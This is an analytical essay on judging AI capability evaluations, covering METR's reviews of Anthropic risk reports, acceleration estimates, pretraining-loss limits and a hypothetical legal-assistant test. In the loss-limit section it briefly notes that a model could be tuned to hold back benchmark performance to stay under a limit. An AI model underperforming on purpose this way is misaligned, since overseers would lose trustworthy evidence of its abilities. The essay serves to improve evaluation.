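Relative assessments depend on the correlations between domains. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, so that developers can draw conclusions about a high-risk domain without testing it exhaustively. This works best when the new model is far behind the old one, because correlation doesn't reliably show which of two similar models is more capable. The benchmarks must also be unsaturated. The forum's examples of common benchmarks include GPQA and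 SWE-bench, and versions of both have since become nearly useless for comparing leading models.

Simulations are more direct, but each participant is expensive. If 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 5 of 20 succeed with it, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of ± 23. The trial doesn't establish that the model helps, but it is also compatible with an increase of 38 points. A developer could truthfully report "no significant effect", but that wouldn't be evidence of safety.

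Developers use expert judgement to decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model has reached a threshold. Averaging the three kinds of result would make little sense, since a low benchmark score can't offset a successful simulated attack.

### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

A review by METR shows how such a judgement can go wrong even when the conclusion is right. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets it out, the argument had three steps:

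1. Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research.
2. AI research is an early proxy for other kinds of research that could be dangerous, including work on weapons.
3. The risk from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, so the evidence for the first step came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly. METR (2026) originally listed this miscount as a significant issue in its review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

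A more basic flaw was that the survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 such answers would look the same whether everyone thought the chance was 1% or 49%. METR also thought the wording could have encouraged low answers, since the question appeared in a table about abilities Anthropic did not expect to see. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.

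METR thought the second step was probably right but said Anthropic needed to argue for it, for example by comparing models with human experts in several fields. It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models ran every experiment and people only chose the overall direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Public use is elicitation on a scale that no laboratory can match, but the results arrive too late to inform the decision to release the model.

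Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

### Has the pace of progress doubled?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used a different threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress caused by automated AI research. Anthropic treats this as an early warning, so crossing it wouldn't mean a catastrophe was close. Because the threshold concerns a rate, measuring it requires a score that covers several generations of models.

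Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, the AECI pools internal and external benchmarks. Internal benchmarks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check what they measure.

The AECI and a narrower test, CoBench, gave different impressions of an unreleased model called Model 2. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress. CoBench measures whether a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic had already solved in its own work. Model 2 scored 62.8% on it, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

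Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it a wide range of skills. If so, the general index understates Model 2's ability in the domain that matters for this threshold. But CoBench may exaggerate the jump. Anthropic removed tasks that Mythos Preview did reliably, which lowers that model's score and probably the scores of models with similar strengths.

In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE quotes it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The private version was more equivocal. It put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's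 Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises what METR staff found during eleven weeks working at Anthropic. Since October 2025, AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

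The AECI also can't show why progress sped up, and the threshold counts only the speedup due to AI. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7, which is short of a doubling. Both the 1.9 and the 80% are too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has.

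A claim that the pace has doubled also needs a scale with equal steps. If the same improvement earns more points in the AECI's upper range, steady progress would look like acceleration. METR had other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't weigh most of it.

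### Pretraining loss as a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, so lower is better. It is continuous and, unlike a benchmark score, has no ceiling of 100%.

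In a reply titled *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, praised loss as a research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the drawbacks and gives some of the figures.

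| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the AECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

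The other drawbacks come from using the number as a limit. Developers could shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the evaluation. A limit could also lead them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss on its own code, outsiders can compare the trends but not the loss levels.

These are good objections to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose quite that. Anthropic favours several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers could also tune a model to stay under an AECI limit by holding back its performance on the benchmarks in the index. A wider set of measures therefore helps only if some of them are hard to game.

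### One legal assistant, two verdicts

A customer deciding how to use a model has an advantage over a developer trying to rule out a catastrophe, because the customer can test the model on the actual work. In Reynolds's hypothetical example, a law firm tests an AI assistant on requests that ask either whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. The assistant drafts a memo on each request, and a lawyer checks it line by line.

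The firm develops its prompts on old files and tests the finished assistant on 200 later requests of each kind. Before seeing any memos, two senior lawyers list the legal authorities each memo must cite. Other people then count the memos with a serious defect before and after review. The firm also reruns every request with misleading cases inserted near the top of the assistant's search results.

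The firm sets its rule before the test. A use passes if the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a serious defect, and every citation leads to a real source. It fails if the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is above 3%, or if any untraceable citation remains after review. Any other result is unresolved.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts (of 200) | Defective after review | 95% bound on the final rate | Verdict |
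|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 | 1 | At most 2.35% | Pass |
| Termination clause, misleading cases added | 46 | 2 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 | 18 | At least 5.90% | Fail |
| Reasonable notice, misleading cases added | 61 | 24 | At least 8.41% | Fail |

The bound of 2.35% is the defect rate at which the firm would have only a 5% chance of seeing one defect or none:

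$$(1-p)^{200} + 200p(1-p)^{199} = 0.05.$$

Similarly, at a defect rate of 5.90%, there would be a 5% chance of finding 18 or more defects. Two untraceable citations also remained in the ordinary notice memos after review, which would have been enough to fail those memos.

"Good at legal work" would hide this difference. A pooled defect rate can make the assistant seem acceptable for both kinds of request when most of them concern termination clauses. Pooling could also lead the firm to reject an assistant that it could safely use for termination clauses, since 19 of the 400 memos across the two ordinary tests, or 4.75%, had defects.

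Most of the difference arises during review, which a benchmark of the model alone cannot measure. The drafts had fairly similar defect rates, 19% and 26%, but review reduced the number of defective memos by 97% for termination clauses and only 65% for reasonable notice.

Even if the assistant passes the test, the firm still has to decide whether to use it by comparing the cost of review with the alternatives, such as using the assistant only to suggest searches. The 3% tolerance is the firm's own choice. The result covers only this version of the assistant and its legal database, so the firm should test again after a major update.

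### Why two sound studies may not form one argument

The firm tested only one assistant, so its results also don't show whether systems with higher benchmark scores write better memos. This hardly matters for its decision, because the firm can rely on direct evidence of the assistant's memo quality instead of the benchmark.

People try to combine the results of separate studies. Reynolds imagines one study in which a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and another in which lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an assistant's drafts. Both results could be accurate while a fifth of the final memos omit a case that decides the issue. The first study supplied the text, so it didn't test the assistant's search, and the lawyers in the second were looking for invented citations, not missing ones. Multiplying 90% by 99% would give a precise figure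 for the reliability of the memos, which neither study measured.

Reynolds gives a real example of a similar gap. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Two studies can't always be combined, even when they cover the same systems, requests and outcomes. Suppose one study finds that 10% of drafts are defective from a system with a high benchmark score, and 40% from a system with a low score. Another finds that lawyers catch 90% of all the defects. Combining these findings predicts final defect rates of 1% and 4%.

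But suppose the stronger system's defects are mostly missing cases, while the weaker system's are mostly obvious inventions. In 1,000 drafts from each, lawyers might catch 50 of the stronger system's 100 defects and all 400 of the weaker system's. The overall catch rate is still 90% (450 of 500), but the defect rate after review is 5% for the stronger system and zero for the weaker one, the reverse of the predicted order.

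In symbols, if $B$ is the benchmark score, $D$ the state of the draft and $Z$ the final result,

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D=d, B)\,P(D=d \mid B).$$

The second study estimated $P(Z \mid D)$, which does not condition on $B$. Substituting it is safe if the benchmark score adds no information about how well review works once the state of the draft is known. An evaluator can check this by reporting the catch rate separately for each system, if the study's records are detailed enough.

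### Questions to ask about someone else's claim

| Question | Fault that the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| Which system, tasks, conditions, outcome and period does the claim cover? | The developer tested something different from what the customer will use |
| Who chose the benchmarks and the pass mark, and had they seen the scores? | Someone selected favourable results |
| Do the benchmarks have separate authors, items and answer formats? | One error counts several times |
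| Do they agree with each other more than with benchmarks from other domains? | The "domain" score mostly reflects general capability |
| What is the score on each part of the domain? | A good average hides a serious failure |
| Does the interval allow for a different choice of benchmarks? | The score is precise only for the benchmarks tested |
| Did the score predict results on tasks left out of it? | Training improved the benchmark scores but not the wider skill |
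| If the claim is that a model can't do something, how hard did anyone try to make it succeed? | A refusal, a missing tool or too few attempts looks like inability |
| Does each study measure what the next one takes as its starting point? | Sound results don't add up to the conclusion |
| Which evidence can outsiders check? | The conclusion depends on trusting the developer |
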